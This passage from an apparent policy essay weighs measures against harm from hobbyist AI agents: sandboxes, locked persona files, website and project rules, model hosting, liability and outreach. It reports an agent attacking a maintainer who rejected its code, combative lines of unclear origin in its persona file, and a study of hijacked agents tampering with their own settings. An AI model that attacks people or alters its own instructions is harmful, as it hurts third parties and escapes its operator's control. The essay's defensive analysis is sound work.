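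Sandboxing mainly protects the operator. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* recommends it for when "the model does something dumb" with files or programs. Rathbun ran in a virtual machine, which didn't help Shambaugh. To protect outsiders, the sandbox also has to limit which websites and accounts the agent can reach. Narrow credentials also limit what the agent can reach. GitHub, for example, issues keys that work only for chosen projects and expire on a set date.

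These limits are a minor inconvenience for most hobbyists, who can raise any that get in the way. The scaffold enforces them, so they work on local models as well as hosted ones. But anyone can change OpenClaw, which is open-source, or switch to an alternative such as Hermes. Better defaults will therefore mostly affect people who don't mind them or don't know about them.

### A persona file the agent can't change

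Rathbun's operator couldn't explain how two combative lines had got into the agent's persona file. Making the file read-only may not prevent such changes, because an agent that can write to the folder may be able to delete the file and replace it.

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), Chen, Denis and colleagues tested how well an operating system can protect an agent's instructions, memory and settings. They assumed an outsider had already taken control of the agent through something it read. They tried 23 kinds of tampering and compared them with the changes agents make during ordinary work. Some controls left other ways to alter the files. Controls that blocked every tested kind of tampering also blocked legitimate changes of the same kind, because the operating system can't distinguish a useful note from a harmful one.

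Backups stored where the agent couldn't alter them restored every damaged file. Someone still had to know which version to trust, and restoring an old one could lose useful work.

Hobbyists may have an easier problem, because few experiments require an agent to rewrite its own personality. The agent needs to update its memory, but the operator could keep the persona file outside the folders it can change. OpenClaw's sandbox can make the agent's whole workspace read-only, though that also stops the agent from saving notes there. Dated backups could also show when a line appeared in the persona file. Neither measure helps if the operator wrote the aggressive lines.

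### Limits set by websites

GitHub's terms of service already require a person to set up an automated account, accept the terms and take responsibility for what the account does. GitHub also limits how fast an account can post, generally to 80 items a minute and 500 an hour. These limits would slow a flood of automated bug reports, but they didn't stop Rathbun, which needed only one comment to send Shambaugh its attack.

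Maintainers can also temporarily restrict comments and code changes to established users or past contributors. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects block code submissions from outsiders or from everyone. These restrictions work equally well against local and hosted agents, but they also exclude people who want to contribute for the first time.

Wikipedia has a gentler system for bots. The operator describes what the bot will do and asks volunteers for approval, which usually follows a short trial. The bot gets its own labelled account, and its operator must respond to complaints. Administrators can block a bot that misbehaves, whatever its operator intended. Wikipedia has used this system for years to manage bots that make huge numbers of edits. But it depends on volunteers having time to read applications, and an agent can edit without approval until somebody notices, as Tom did.

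### Rules in open-source projects

Matplotlib's rule that a person must understand any submitted code kept Rathbun's contribution out, but it didn't stop the agent from submitting it or attacking the person who enforced the rule. Projects could put such a rule in a file that coding agents read before they start. Agents that follow instructions, like those in AI Village, would probably obey it.

Fedora's policy, which its council approved in October 2025, allows AI-assisted work but holds contributors accountable for it and requires them to disclose significant use of AI. Reviewers may use AI for advice but not to make the final decision. Even so, about seven weeks passed between the first suspicious activity on the volunteer's account and Adam Williamson's email about it. A disclosure rule relies on the operator's honesty, and if a thief controlled the account, the thief was unlikely to follow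 it.

Some projects ban anyone who submits bad AI-generated reports, according to Axios. The ban depends on the quality of the report, so maintainers don't have to prove the sender's motive or whether an agent was involved. They still have to read the first bad report, and a banned operator can open another account. Curl's decision to stop paying for reports discourages people who want money but has no obvious effect on people who are merely curious.

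There is no good measurement of how well any of these rules work. A useful one would compare the number of bad submissions before and after a project changed its rules, and count the first-time human contributors the project lost.

### Acting on copies of uncensored models

Sites that host models could try to limit the spread of uncensored ones. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs argues that acting against people who remove safety tuning achieves little, because others have already copied their models. Three accounts made just over half of the compressed copies, so changes involving those accounts could affect far more of the supply.

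The case is weaker than it sounds. One of those three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs writes that the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but doesn't report how many it found. If they do, removing a copier, like removing a producer, leaves copies available. Other volunteers could also take over the work, since much of it is automated.

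Removing whole accounts would also affect many lawful users. Of the more than 26,000 models the student in Cyprus had published, 364 (about 1.4%) were uncensored copies. (10a Labs gives 6%, which doesn't match its own totals.) Closing that account would remove over 25,000 other models. Hugging Face could remove individual models instead, but it would have to decide whether novelists and security researchers should lose them too. A milder option would be to leave the models online but out of the default catalogue of tools like Ollama.

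Model hosts can affect people who run models at home only by acting before those people download a copy. Such action would also have made little difference in the known hobbyist cases, because few of them depended on an uncensored model.

### Identifiers, registration and liability

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running AI system an identifier linked to information such as who is responsible for it and any past incidents. A website could check the identifier before letting an agent post, and a victim would know where to complain without having to trace the agent.

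An operator with a local model could leave the identifier out. Websites would therefore have to refuse unidentified agents, but an agent that controls an ordinary web browser can look much like a person. A strict check might force everyone to prove they are human. Identifiers could also expose people who have good reasons to be anonymous, unless a trusted organisation kept their names and released them only after a serious complaint.

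Governments could require operators to register, as the United States does with hobbyists who fly drones weighing more than 250 grams. Those hobbyists pay only $5 and mark a registration number on the drone. The rule would probably be harder to enforce for agents, because drones are sold and flown where others can see them, while anyone can copy agent software for free and run it out of sight. The people most likely to register an agent are probably those who would have supervised it anyway.

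Strict liability would make operators pay for the harm their agents cause even if they had been careful, which a negligence rule would not. Operators would then have a reason to ask whether an experiment is worth running at all. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability and compulsory insurance for advanced AI, but he is mainly concerned with companies whose systems could cause a catastrophe.

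These ideas are hard to apply to hobbyists in practice. A teenager may have no money to pay damages. Insurance would solve that, but insurers need to know how often agents cause losses, and nobody has those figures. Victims would still have to find the operator, whether the model ran locally or was hosted.

### Reaching people before they cause harm

Outreach tries to change what operators want to do. The closest precedent is the UK National Crime Agency's work with young hackers. Officers visit or write to people who seem to be drifting into computer crime, explain the law, and suggest legal ways to use their skills, such as competitions. The rate of later offences among those referred was low, but there was no comparison group, so this doesn't show that the visits worked.

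The evidence for the agency's advertising is better. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts that appeared when young men in the UK searched for paid services that knock websites or gamers offline. It used the adverts to tell them that such attacks are illegal.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier and colleagues studied how this campaign and other police operations affected the number of attacks. They used five years of records from decoy servers, which look to attackers like machines they can exploit, and the attack totals that some of the services published about themselves. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week with a statistical model, so they could look for changes after each police action.

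During the advertising campaign, attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while attacks on US targets continued to rise. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. When a popular hacking forum closed its market for these services, attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018 that shut down services and led to arrests reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

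The comparison with the United States makes it more likely that the adverts helped, but they were not shown to people chosen at random, so some other change in the UK at the same time could explain the difference. The decoy servers record where the victims are but not who paid for the attacks. The conclusion therefore depends on many British customers having attacked British targets, which is plausible for gamers but not certain.

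Some of this should carry over to agents. Both groups include curious young people who may not have thought about the victim, and a warning could reach them just before they start. The installation screen would be a better place for it than a search advert, because every new operator sees it, including those who use local models. The message would have to be different, because paying for an attack is a crime but running an agent usually isn't. A short account of what happened to Shambaugh might persuade someone who hadn't considered third parties, but it could also give ideas to someone who wants attention. OpenClaw's developers could test the warning by showing it to a random half of new users and comparing how many in each half kept approvals on.

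The table compares the measures from the point of view of a hobbyist. "Local model" means one running on the operator's own computer.

| Measure | Does it reach an operator with a local model? | Cost to ordinary experimenters | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before publishing or buying | Yes, until the operator turns it off | High for experiments that depend on the agent acting alone | Plausible, but no controlled test |
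| Spending and time limits | Yes, though there may be no model bill to cap | Low | Strong for preventing large bills, weak for other harm |
| Sandboxes and narrow credentials | Yes, until the operator loosens them | Moderate, mainly in set-up time | Good for protecting the operator, weaker for third parties |
| A locked persona file | Yes, until the operator unlocks it | Low, unless the experiment is about self-modification | Tests of tampering, not of gradual change |
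| Website limits and bot approval | Yes, whenever the agent uses the site | Low to moderate | Long use on Wikipedia, but little measurement |
| Project rules against agents | Yes, if maintainers notice the agent | Low for most, high for newcomers whom a project shuts out | A few cases |
| Action on copied models | Only before the download | High for lawful users of those models | Weak, since copies seem to survive |
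| Identifiers and registration | Only where websites demand them | Loss of anonymity and some paperwork | Mostly proposals |
| Strict liability and insurance | Yes, if the victim finds the operator | Potentially high, even for careful people | Mostly theory |
| Outreach | Yes | Almost none | One encouraging study of a different activity |

### Leaving room for amateur research

Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune that there is little chance of squashing people's curiosity about OpenClaw. Trying to do so would also discourage useful experiments, because amateurs can test things that companies have little reason to test or publish. They can run an agent for months on a cheap computer, or give it an odd task that no customer would pay for. Open-weight models are especially useful for this because a downloaded model stays the same, so other people can repeat the experiment, whereas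 a company may change or withdraw a hosted model.

Rules against misuse can also discourage useful work. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the threat of losing an account deters independent researchers from testing AI systems, and they asked companies to protect good-faith testers. But a careless operator could use the same protection as an excuse.

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, provided they work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The policy doesn't require professional credentials, so careful amateurs can qualify. AI companies could apply the same test to hobbyists, for example by not suspending the accounts of people who keep their agents on closed networks and publish what they find.

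A closed network can't show how an unsuspecting stranger would react to an agent. Adam Binksmith of AI Village had a similar reason for giving his agents real email accounts. But most questions about strangers can be studied with people who have agreed to take part. An experimenter can recruit volunteers, tell them that an agent may contact them sometime in the next month, and let them leave whenever they like. The volunteers will be a little less surprised than Rob Pike was, which makes the experiment less realistic, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for getting their consent first.
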